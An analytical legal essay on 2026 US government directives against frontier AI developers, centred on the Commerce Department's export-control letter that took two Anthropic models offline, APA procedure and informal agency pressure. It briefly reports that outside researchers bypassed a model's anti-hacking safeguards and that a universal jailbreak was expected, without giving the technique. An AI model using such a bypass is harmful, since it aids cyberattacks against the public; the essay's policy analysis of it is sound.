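# Procedural safeguards for nonpublic government directives against AI systems

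## How agencies act informally, and how they have done so against AI

United States federal agencies have two well-known ways of telling private companies what to do. They can write a regulation for a whole industry, after publishing a draft and taking comments, or they can bring a case against one company and decide it after a trial-like hearing. Most of their decisions are made in neither way. An official writes a letter, calls a meeting or phones the company, and the company changes its plans. Lawyers call this informal agency action, and agencies use it in areas as different as pension plans, customs duties and bank lending. In 2026 they extended it to frontier models, the most capable AI models. By June, Axios's *AI+ Government* (2026) was describing a "shadow AI policy" made up of interventions against particular companies, with few published standards.

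When an agency privately tells a company to withdraw or hold back an AI model, what procedure it owes, to whom, and when depends in large part on whether the company has a legal duty to obey. Here, *directive* means any government communication that tells a company to do something or to stop. An *order* is a directive that is legally binding and carries penalties. A *request* is a directive that is not legally binding, though the company may fear what will happen if it refuses.

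### The events of 2026

The companies concerned are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the leading American developers of frontier models.

- February: The Department of Defense began a legal and political fight with Anthropic, which the administration has sought to designate a "supply chain risk", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.
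- 21 May: The White House called off the signing of an executive order on AI about three hours before the ceremony, as Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call*.
- 2 June: President Trump issued an order that called for a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing.
- 9 June: Anthropic released one model in two versions, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners, by the account in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).
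- 12 June: The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from both versions, and the company shut them off for every customer, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).
- 26 June: The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations.
- 26 June: OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group of vetted partners, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).
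- 30 June: The government lifted its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored access the next day.
- 8 July: Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.
- Early August: The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework and declined to publish it.
- October and November: Anthropic and then Google halted AI research on code-breaking at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), according to a Reuters report that Faisal (2026) summarised in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*.
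- 30 November: The Information reported that OpenAI had paused similar work.
- 5 December: OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet.
- 6 December: Reuters reported that the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions on such research, in a story carried as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

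### Rules, orders and adjudication

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets default procedures for federal agencies. Under the APA, a binding agency decision is normally either a rule or an order. A rule is an agency statement "of general or particular applicability and future effect" that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. An order is the final disposition of any other matter, including licensing. The term is therefore broader than in everyday use and covers, for example, a decision to grant a veteran's benefit. Adjudication is the process that produces an order. *Informal Administrative Adjudication* (Harrington and Sheffner, 2021), a primer for Congress, quotes one appeals court's description of adjudication as "virtually any agency action that is not rulemaking".

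The words "or particular" make the distinction less clear, because they allow a rule to apply to a single company. Courts mostly ask instead whether the agency has settled the position of specific parties based on facts peculiar to them. Two Denver tax cases show the difference. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had charged the residents of one district a particular tax, and the Supreme Court held that they should have had a hearing. In *Bi-Metallic* (1915), state boards had raised the taxable value of all property in Denver, and the Court held that nobody had a constitutional right to be heard. The Court distinguished *Londoner* because it involved a small number of people who were "exceptionally affected, in each case upon individual grounds".

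Under that test, a letter about one company and two named models looks like adjudication. A standard that officials mean to apply to every developer looks more like a rule, even if they deliver it to one developer at a time. The label affects which procedures the agency must follow. An agency must normally publish a binding rule in draft and take comments on it. The constitutional guarantee of due process, which usually means notice and a chance to answer, applies to adjudication but generally not to rulemaking.

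Adjudication is either formal or informal. Formal adjudication resembles a civil trial. The parties present evidence and cross-examine witnesses, an administrative law judge with protection against dismissal presides, and the decision must state findings and rest on the hearing record. An agency must use this process when a statute calls for a hearing "on the record" or directly invokes the APA's formal provisions. All other adjudication is informal, including hearings on federal employees' discrimination claims, which involve discovery and witnesses, and customs tariff rulings, which may involve no hearing.

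Most federal adjudicators are not administrative law judges. Harrington and Sheffner report that the federal government had 1,931 administrative law judges in March 2017, with 1,655 at the Social Security Administration and 276 at all other agencies. A 2018 study counted at least 10,831 adjudicators of other kinds, more than 7,000 of them patent examiners. Congress and the agencies depart from the trial model because it is slow, caseloads are heavy, and a gentler procedure sometimes suits the people concerned, as with veterans.

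Agency decisions about releasing frontier models are informal almost by default. Congress has passed no statute on the release of these models, so no statute requires a hearing on the record. Even if one did, the APA exempts from its formal provisions decisions that rest solely on "inspections, tests, or elections", as well as military and foreign affairs functions. A decision to hold back a model because of a test result or a foreign threat might well fit one of these exemptions.

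### The minimum for an informal decision

The APA provides very little procedural protection in informal adjudication. The main provision is section 555 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code. Anyone whom an agency compels to appear may bring a lawyer. An interested person may appear before officials "so far as the orderly conduct of public business permits". The agency must conclude a matter within a reasonable time. Under section 555(e), an agency that denies a written application, petition or other request must give prompt notice and, unless it is affirming an earlier denial or the reason is obvious, "a brief statement of the grounds for denial".

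That last duty is the closest the APA comes to a general right to reasons, but it fits the events of 2026 badly because it arises when an agency refuses a request. A developer that receives an unexpected letter has made no request, so on a plain reading it would first have to petition the agency to withdraw the directive. If the agency refused, the developer could then claim a brief statement of the reasons.

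Licence holders have more protection. Under section 558(c) of the U.S. Code, an agency must give written notice of the facts and an opportunity to comply before it suspends or withdraws a licence, except in cases of wilfulness or where "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". The exception is broad. An AI developer that needed no permission to release its model also has no licence for the agency to withdraw, and so may have less protection than it would under the licensing system that the administration disclaims.

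Judges also cannot fill the gap with their own ideas of fairness. The U.S. Supreme Court settled this in 1990 in *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. The LTV Corp*. The agency that insures private pensions had terminated several plans at LTV, a steel company in bankruptcy. LTV then set up new plans that put its workers in much the same position as before. The agency objected and restored the old plans, including their liabilities. LTV said that if the old plans were then terminated again, the restoration would raise the agency's claim against it from about $2 billion to more than $3 billion.

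An appeals court found the agency's procedure unfair because the agency had not told LTV what material it would rely on, given it an adequate chance to offer contrary evidence, followed ascertainable standards, or explained how it applied them. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that section 555 sets the "minimal requirements" for informal adjudication and that these do not include what the appeals court had demanded. Courts may not add to them unless due process or another statute requires more. A developer that complained in 2026 of missing details, secret evidence and unknown standards would be repeating LTV's argument, and would lose if it relied on the APA alone.

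The ruling was limited in two ways. The Court did not decide what the Constitution might have required, because LTV had not claimed a violation of due process. The Court also kept to *Overton Park* (1971), which requires an agency to explain itself well enough for a court to judge its reasoning at the time it acted. But that duty exists to help the reviewing court, and the company may get the explanation only after it has sued and the court has sent the matter back to the agency.

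Some directives are exempt even from Section 555. A provision of the U.S. Code exempts functions under the main export-control statute, with narrow exceptions, from that section and the other APA sections on adjudication and judicial review.

### Order, request and supervision

The government has sent directives to AI companies through three channels. One is a binding order to a single company, as in the June letter to Anthropic. An agency needs statutory authority to issue such an order, and the company receives a document that its lawyers can read and perhaps contest.

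OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 is an example of the second channel, a request backed by government power. An agency can make such a request without a statute, and there may be no public document of it. Requests are also hard to challenge in court, because courts usually review only final agency action, meaning a decision that completes the agency's process and has legal consequences. If the company had no duty to comply, the government can argue that it made no such decision.

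The third channel is continuing confidential supervision, in which officials examine a company's unreleased models and raise concerns, and the company adjusts. Bank regulators have long worked this way. When the controls on Fable 5 ended, Anthropic promised to give government evaluators expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to assign staff to work with them, and to notify officials of significant misuse. It presented these commitments partly as existing practice and partly as its own proposals. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He identified neither the models nor his sources for these claims, so the scale of the practice is uncertain. If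 the report is right, many of the important decisions may happen before a model is released, when the public would be unlikely to notice its withdrawal.

### Notice, review and publication

Three safeguards could apply to any of these channels, and they protect different people. Notice with a chance to answer mainly protects the company, but it also helps the agency, because the developer usually knows the most about its own model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. An agency can give notice before a directive takes effect (prior process) or afterwards (later process). In an emergency, only later process may be feasible.

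Review means that someone other than the deciding official examines the decision. The reviewer is usually a court, but could be an independent panel or an inspector, and any of them needs a written reason for the decision. Publication informs people who were not involved. An agency can publish the standard it applies, the individual decision, or only the number of directives it has issued, and it can wait until the danger has passed. Each safeguard can exist without the others, so a company might get full notice and a prompt review while its customers and the public learn nothing.

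### Why officials choose informality, and who pays for it

The most obvious attraction of acting informally is speed. Anthropic received the June letter at 5:21 p.m. and had to comply at once. Agencies using a slower procedure would also have to keep up with the industry. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who observed that developers once released six models within three months, about the length of the 90-day review window then under discussion.

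Secrecy matters most when a public explanation would do harm. For example, a public notice that identified a weakness in widely used encryption would help attackers find it. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China might steal the laboratories' work, and the government also wanted to warn the public without causing panic. He called the arrangement something like "a secret regulatory regime" but judged the joint handling of the encryption problem "smart, proactive thinking".

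Agencies also act informally because it gives them flexibility. Officials can fit a directive to one model's faults and drop it once the company has repaired them, whereas a regulation sets a threshold that the next generation of models may make useless. But acting informally also means that nobody has agreed in advance what to do. Frazier and Rozenshtein expect a White House without a settled process to overreach when a serious AI-based attack comes, because it will be improvising under political pressure.

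Informality also lowers the risk of a lawsuit. Writers at Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed mandatory preclearance without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly have stopped an attempt. Making a request instead avoids that legal challenge. This is a weaker justification for informality than speed or secrecy, which matter more when the model is more dangerous, because an agency gains the same protection from litigation whether or not the danger is real.

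Such a directive harms the company first. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it responded to an order about foreigners by shutting the model down for everyone. The order also covered the company's own foreign employees. Customers lost a product that some had begun to build on, with no warning and nobody in government to ask. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the decision was not based on a formal testing process or agreed threshold. Customers who cannot predict the next withdrawal may also delay adopting new models, including those who would use them to defend their networks.

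Rivals may gain sales while a competitor's model is offline, but they have to guess at the standard their own models must meet. The Center for American Progress, a think tank sharply critical of the administration, describes a worse hypothetical case, in which a president could hold back one company's model and let a favoured competitor release its own. It concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Without a published standard or reasons, people outside the government cannot tell a justified emergency measure from a mistake or a grudge, or know whether officials have examined a dangerous model and let it through.

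## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

The Commerce Department's 12 June letter to Anthropic is the best documented of the year's directives. Bloomberg published it four days later, and officials and company staff gave reporters detailed accounts of its origins that conflict on several points. The case shows that an agency can take AI models offline with a single letter, using an export-control tool it normally applies to computer chips.

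### From release to withdrawal

Before releasing Fable 5 on 9 June, Anthropic spent weeks testing the model's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and outside organisations. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts the total at thousands of hours. Reports differ on whether officials had cleared the release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company, who recalled that Anthropic had told officials the date several times and that they did not object. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the company claimed it had explicit approval to deploy the model. No law required approval, so the difference does not affect whether the later order was valid. It does affect whether the order was fair, because a company with official approval has little reason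 to expect a ban three days later.

Weeks before the order, some officials had already considered export controls because Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos, but they held off when Anthropic revoked that access (Duncan, 2026, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*).

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, told the administration that its researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against use for hacking. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. According to Axios, at least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

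Before sending the letter, officials demanded on Friday that Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, either fix the problem or remove the models, Fortune (2026) reported. One official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get the company to pull the latest model. An Anthropic source described a 1 p.m. call in which officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without further detail. The models were still up when the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5. According to Quartz (2026), President Trump had personally authorised the restriction and chosen the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to coordinate the government's side.

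### The talks and the return of the models

Negotiations began the next day. Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, spoke for the government, and Anthropic sent its co-founder Tom Brown and its head of public policy, Sarah Heck. On Sunday more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking officials to lift the restrictions. On Monday Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department, according to a Reuters story that Dawn published as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

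In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and left the controls on Fable 5 in place. He also wrote, without elaborating, that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. By then the talks had gone beyond one weakness in one product to how Anthropic would release models, while its newest ones were unavailable to most customers.

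Lutnick withdrew the controls on Tuesday 30 June, after 18 days, and customers regained access the next day, although some reports date its return to 30 June. He announced on X that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He confirmed the withdrawal in a third letter, addressed to Brown, which Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it would begin restoring access "tomorrow", and on 1 July it added a note that both models were back.

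Fable 5 came back with an additional classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also stopped harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Fox Business found it unclear which changes or assurances had led officials to withdraw the controls. In October, the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) still noted criticism that the reversal was opaque.

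### Two accounts of the weakness

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, set out the government's case on X on 13 June. According to a summary by Tom's Hardware, he said a partner trusted by both sides had shown how to get past the guardrails that separate the consumer model from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, had imposed the controls "reluctantly" when he declined, and wanted to lift them as soon as Anthropic had repaired the flaw. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) quotes Sacks's description of the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials who spoke to Politico called the controls a last resort after hours of begging and believed that Amazon's findings were "proof" enough, according to a summary by IAPP,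 an association of privacy professionals.

Anthropic described the bypass as narrow. In a 12 June statement, it wrote that the technique had found a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. After two more weeks of review, Anthropic reported that several weaker models had found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report".

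Anthropic has made the stronger public case about how serious this particular finding was. It named the models it had tested and said what they could do, while officials offered descriptions such as Sacks's. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself, and the government may have had evidence it could not share. Officials could also reasonably worry that a minor bypass in the first week might be an early sign of a worse one. Researchers had got past some of the safeguards within days of a release that Anthropic said reached hundreds of millions of people, and Anthropic expected that somebody would eventually find a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of a model's dangerous abilities.

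The alleged refusal is harder to judge. Neither side disputes that officials asked for action before they issued the order, or that Anthropic left the models online until the order came. They differ on how much the company knew when it made that choice. A developer told only of a "national security threat" can shut a model down but doesn't know what to repair. By the evening of 12 June, Anthropic had seen a demonstration of the technique and a report it took to be the basis of the order. Its statement does not give the time it saw them. If it had them before the 90 minutes ran out, Sacks's complaint is much stronger.

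### How an is-informed letter works

Lutnick used an is-informed letter. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, normally set licence requirements in public for listed goods, destinations and users. With an is-informed letter, the department adds a requirement for one company by notifying that company, with no draft rule or comment period.

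The department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the government does not publish them and that they often precede broader public restrictions. A private letter makes sense in those cases because the exporter learns which customer to avoid, and the customer gets no warning that might help it find another supplier. The June letter covered every foreign person, so there was no suspect customer to keep uninformed, and the models' withdrawal was bound to become public within hours.

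The regulation that Lutnick cited, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, gives the power of notice to the bureau and does not specify an official. A stricter neighbouring rule on military users, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), allows only the deputy assistant secretary for export administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, to give notice. It also requires officials to confirm an oral notice in writing within two working days. The secretary signed the June letter himself.

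The Bureau of Industry and Security's letter need only tell the company that specific exports require a licence because of an unacceptable risk that they will reach military intelligence in certain countries. The regulation does not oblige the bureau to describe its evidence, set an expiry date or hear the company first. Lutnick's central instruction began: "Until further notice, you must submit an application for an individually-validated license". The requirement applied before any export of either model to any destination, and before any transfer to a foreign person "wherever located", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, while Reuters reported that he had cited the risk of diversion to military intelligence in China, Russia and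 elsewhere. Both descriptions are fair, because he stated the conclusion the regulation requires but not the facts behind it.

Such a letter takes effect when the company receives it. Under several older provisions of this kind in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), even a shipment already in transit must stop until the exporter gets a licence. For an online service, the nearest equivalent is cutting off people while they are using it.

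In principle, the company could apply for a licence. The letter directed Anthropic to the Bureau of Industry and Security's online portal, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. But the bureau reviews applications under section 744.22 with a "presumption of denial", so the licence requirement was close to a ban. The letter was to remain in force until the bureau sent another revising or rescinding it. Neither the regulation nor the letter required anyone to reconsider the controls by a set date, and they ended when Lutnick decided to lift them.

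### A rule about military intelligence and a ban on all foreigners

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. The first was section 744.22, which the bureau introduced in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). The section names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, along with the countries in two groups subject to stricter controls. Its list of military-intelligence bodies includes Russia's GRU, the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department, and agencies in Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria.

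A "military-intelligence end use" covers only developing, producing, operating, maintaining or repairing certain weapons and military items, or building something into them, in support of a military-intelligence body. Asking a chatbot to look for flaws in a bank's software does not obviously qualify. But the bureau may also act on the risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, which suits this case better. A model that can find and exploit software flaws would be useful to the GRU even if the GRU never connected it to a weapon. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis.

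The difficulty is the order's scope. The regulation refers to "specific exports" and particular countries, while the letter covered a hospital in France and a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's offices. The government could reply that anyone with an internet connection can pose as a customer in a friendly country, so a ban limited to the named countries could be evaded. Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries voluntarily, according to Axios, so a ban confined to them would have added little. That argument supports some control beyond the named countries, but it is much less convincing for Anthropic's foreign staff, whose identities the company knows and some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

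### Interim controls and the missing process

The second ground was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), a provision of the 2018 Act under which the commerce secretary controls emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

Subsection (a) of the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* sets up a continuing process in which several departments identify these technologies. They must consider how far foreign countries have developed them, how controls would affect their development in the United States, and whether controls would work. The process must also include "a notice and comment period". Subsection (b)(1) then allows controls, including interim ones, on technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", according to the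 text reproduced by the legal reference site LegalFix. The statute's example of an interim control is "informing a person that a license is required for export", so Congress expressly approved is-informed letters for these technologies. It is unclear whether officials may send one before the process has identified the technology.

On the most natural reading they may not, because "identified" refers to something already done. An interim letter would then fill the gap between identifying a technology and publishing a full regulation. The government's best answer is that an interim power would be of little use in an emergency if it had to wait for public comments. That is a sensible policy argument, but it requires reading an exception into the text. Subsection (b)(2) creates another difficulty. It requires the secretary to consider restricted countries and likely uses and users when he sets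 the level of control, and a uniform worldwide requirement gives little sign that he did.

In July, S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, had told a House budget hearing that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not require one. He said that for is-informed letters, "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" as for a licence, which the State, Defense and Energy departments normally sign off on. This is a credible account of how the bureau handles such letters, but the review he described is for individual licence applications. The process in section 4817 is for identifying technologies, and his reported testimony does not explain why the bureau could do without it.

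The two grounds are separate, so the order could stand on either one alone. If section 744.22 was enough by itself, the missing process would not matter. But both grounds fail if giving a customer access to a model over the internet is not an export.

### Whether using a model is an export

Under the regulations, a company exports technology when it sends it abroad. It also makes a "deemed export" when it releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, because the law treats that release as a shipment to the person's home country. When someone abroad or in the United States asks Fable 5 a question, the model stays on a server and the user receives only an answer.

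Rozenshtein considers the legal framework "facially plausible" and separates three things the government might be trying to control. The first is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. They fit export law best, since anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. But ordinary customers never receive the weights, so controlling them would mainly affect foreign employees. The second is the model's answers. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using other controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. The third is any use of the running model, which is what the order stopped. Rozenshtein considers this the most doubtful, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreign customers' use of American software online. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act,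 which would extend the controls to remote access. He concludes that the government would have to defend a complete ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop dangerous answers.

Rozenshtein published this on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg printed the letter. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog written once the text was available, found his theory about answers hard to apply. Lutnick had imposed the requirement on the two models themselves. He had not mentioned individual answers or named any controlled item that those answers might help someone build.

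The essay also gives reasons to doubt that access amounts to a "release". In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. Mayer Brown adds that three of the bureau's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treat remote use of cloud software as outside the controls when no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied for years on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website at the end of June.

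Commerce would probably reply that access to a model resembles a slow transfer of the technology if distillation can carry the model's abilities abroad. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering software. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code, the version that a computer runs, to the source code that programmers wrote, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of difficult extraction does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one.

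The authority therefore looks sound for weights, arguable for some answers, and weak for ordinary use, which made up nearly all of what the order stopped. A customer's lawsuit, filed on 23 June, raises the same objection. The essay finds that sanctions law would have been an even weaker basis, partly because Congress has barred controls on "informational materials" under the main sanctions statute. Mayer Brown suggests another option within export law. Once officials know which technical abilities worry them, the bureau could publish a control in a temporary category of its list instead of sending a private letter. Every developer would then know the threshold, though the problem with remote access would remain.

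### Twelve questions from Congress

On 18 June, Representatives Sam Liccardo, Ted Lieu, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, two Democrats and two Republicans, sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for answers by 26 June and offered to hold a classified meeting if necessary. Their letter mistakenly cites section 4817(b)(2), which deals with levels of control, for the interagency and comment process. That process is in subsection (a)(2), but their question about it is still sound.

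It is unclear whether the department ever replied. Some answers came out through Bloomberg's publication of the June letter, Kessler's testimony and interviews with people on both sides. The table groups the twelve questions by subject.

| What the members asked | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| Which legal authorities the department relied on | The two grounds in the letter |
| Whether it followed the process for identifying emerging technologies, and if not, why | Kessler's testimony that there was no interagency review and no need for one |
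| What facts supported the finding of a military-intelligence risk | The finding, without the facts |
| Which technical evaluations it used, and who prepared them | Kessler's reference to a testing centre within the department, but no report |
| Whether other models had the same ability, and whether officials had tested them to the same standard | Anthropic's own comparison, but no government results |
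| When officials first raised concerns, whether they asked for voluntary action, and whether they shared their facts | Conflicting accounts from Sacks, Anthropic and unnamed sources |
| What criteria and timetable would govern a licence, the end of the controls or the return of access | References to "safeguards" and "diversion risks" in the later letters, but no criteria |
| Who would decide whether access could return | Lutnick's letters, which do not explain how he reached the decision |
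| Whether other developers would receive such letters, and whether a general rule would follow | Kessler's expectation that the government would develop more rules |

The lack of a technical evaluation is the most serious of these gaps. When a committee member asked about Jassy's reported intervention, Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and attributed it to an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's testing centre. Yet Anthropic reported at the end of June that researchers from the centre had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The two statements may be compatible, since the centre could have tested the old safeguards after the order, or found them strong but not strong enough, but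 nobody outside the government can tell without a dated evaluation.

The other large gap is the standard for future models. An anonymous official told Axios in June that other companies' models did not reach the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would need to go through the administration. That remark is the closest officials came to stating a general threshold. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government had the authority to make the next laboratory come forward "voluntarily". Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary route in the president's June executive order.

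## Why companies obey requests that are not orders

Kessler answers Bera by describing how a request can work almost as well as an order. An official has a power that could badly hurt a company, the company knows it, and neither side needs to mention it. The agency may license the company's products, inspect them, buy them, or decide how strictly to read an unclear rule, and it will still have that power when the company releases its next product. A manager who receives a request from such an agency has to compare what the company would lose by complying with what it would probably lose by refusing.

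Suppose a delay would cost a developer $10 million and a forced withdrawal would cost it $100 million. Delay is then the cheaper choice if the developer thinks refusal has more than a one in ten chance of leading to a withdrawal. Even a strong legal case offers limited protection, because customers leave during the weeks before a judge rules, and the APA lets courts set aside an agency's decision but not award damages for lost sales. The developer may comply even if the official intends no threat, because it only has to think that one is possible.

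### The debate over agency threats

Lars Noah, a law professor, named the practice in *Administrative Arm-Twisting in the Shadow of Congressional Delegations of Authority* (1997). An agency engages in arm-twisting when it threatens to impose a penalty or withhold a benefit to get "voluntary" agreement to something it could not have required directly. For example, a company waiting for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a new drug has a strong incentive to accept an extra condition, even one with no basis in the statute. The FDA also had no power at the time to order most product recalls, but companies regularly recalled products at its request because it could seize goods or issue damaging publicity. Noah's main concern was that agencies could exceed the powers Congress had given them without a court ever finding out. A company that has agreed to a request has little to appeal,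 and companies rarely sue an agency they will soon need again.

Tim Wu, also a law professor, defended the practice in *Agency Threats* (2011). He thought the warnings that agencies give in letters, speeches and private meetings were most useful when an industry is changing fast and the facts are unclear. An agency that writes a rule too early may put a bad guess into law for years, and one that does nothing may let a harmful practice become too established to remove. A warning lets an agency act early, and officials can easily drop it when they learn more. Wu thought informal methods were much harder to justify in mature industries.

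In *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (2014), Jerry Brito replied that threats avoid the public comment and judicial review that keep agencies within their authority. Uncertainty is also an awkward justification for threats, because officials who know too little to write a rule may also know too little to tell a company what to do.

Frontier AI is close to the kind of industry Wu had in mind, because developers release new models every few months and nobody is sure what the next ones will be able to do. But his argument works only if officials find out when they are wrong. They are less likely to find out when the companies' rivals, customers and outside experts never hear of the warning. Brito's preference for ordinary legal process is most persuasive when a mistake can be undone. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June, but it cannot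 undo the harm people have already done with the model. Nobody can withdraw a published method for breaking a code. Wu's defence is therefore stronger for the NSA's requests about cryptography than for the request to limit GPT-5.6.

### What companies told Parrillo

The best evidence on why companies comply comes from *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), a study by Yale law professor Nicholas Parrillo. He studied guidance, the documents in which agencies announce how they read the law or plan to use their discretion. Guidance is not legally binding, but companies had complained for decades that in practice they had to follow it. Parrillo interviewed 135 people from agencies, industry and non-governmental organisations, in fields including drugs, banking and environmental regulation. They were not a random sample, so the interviews can explain why companies comply but cannot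 measure how often they do.

He found that the pressure to follow guidance was often strong, and he traced it to four features of a company's position. A company that needs approval before it can act, such as a drug maker, cannot risk a long argument while its application waits. A company that officials inspect repeatedly under rules too complicated to follow perfectly needs their goodwill. Many companies also employ compliance staff, who tend to argue internally for doing what the agency wants. Finally, any company has to consider how likely the agency is to bring a case against it and how much that would cost.

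Parrillo found that officials often had ordinary reasons for refusing to depart from their guidance. Considering an exception takes staff time, and granting one to a company may lead its competitors to complain of favouritism. He did not find that officials generally set out to coerce anyone. If he is right, telling officials not to make threats would achieve little, because a polite request from a powerful agency already creates most of the pressure to comply.

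Frontier developers had most of these reasons to comply in 2026, although they did not formally need approval. They met the same government testers with each new model, they employed safety and policy staff who often favoured outside testing, and after 12 June they knew how much harm a single letter could do. They were also worse off than Parrillo's companies in one respect, because a company can show published guidance to its lawyers and compare it with the agency's treatment of a rival, which is much harder to do with a telephone call.

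### How Executive Order 14409 works

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June created a voluntary review process for developers. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to set it up with other officials. They were to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models are covered after consulting other officials.

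A developer can ask whether the order covers a model it is still building. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order does not limit how long the partner stage may last before public release. It contains no pass mark, no procedure for responding to alarming findings, and no power to stop a release. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

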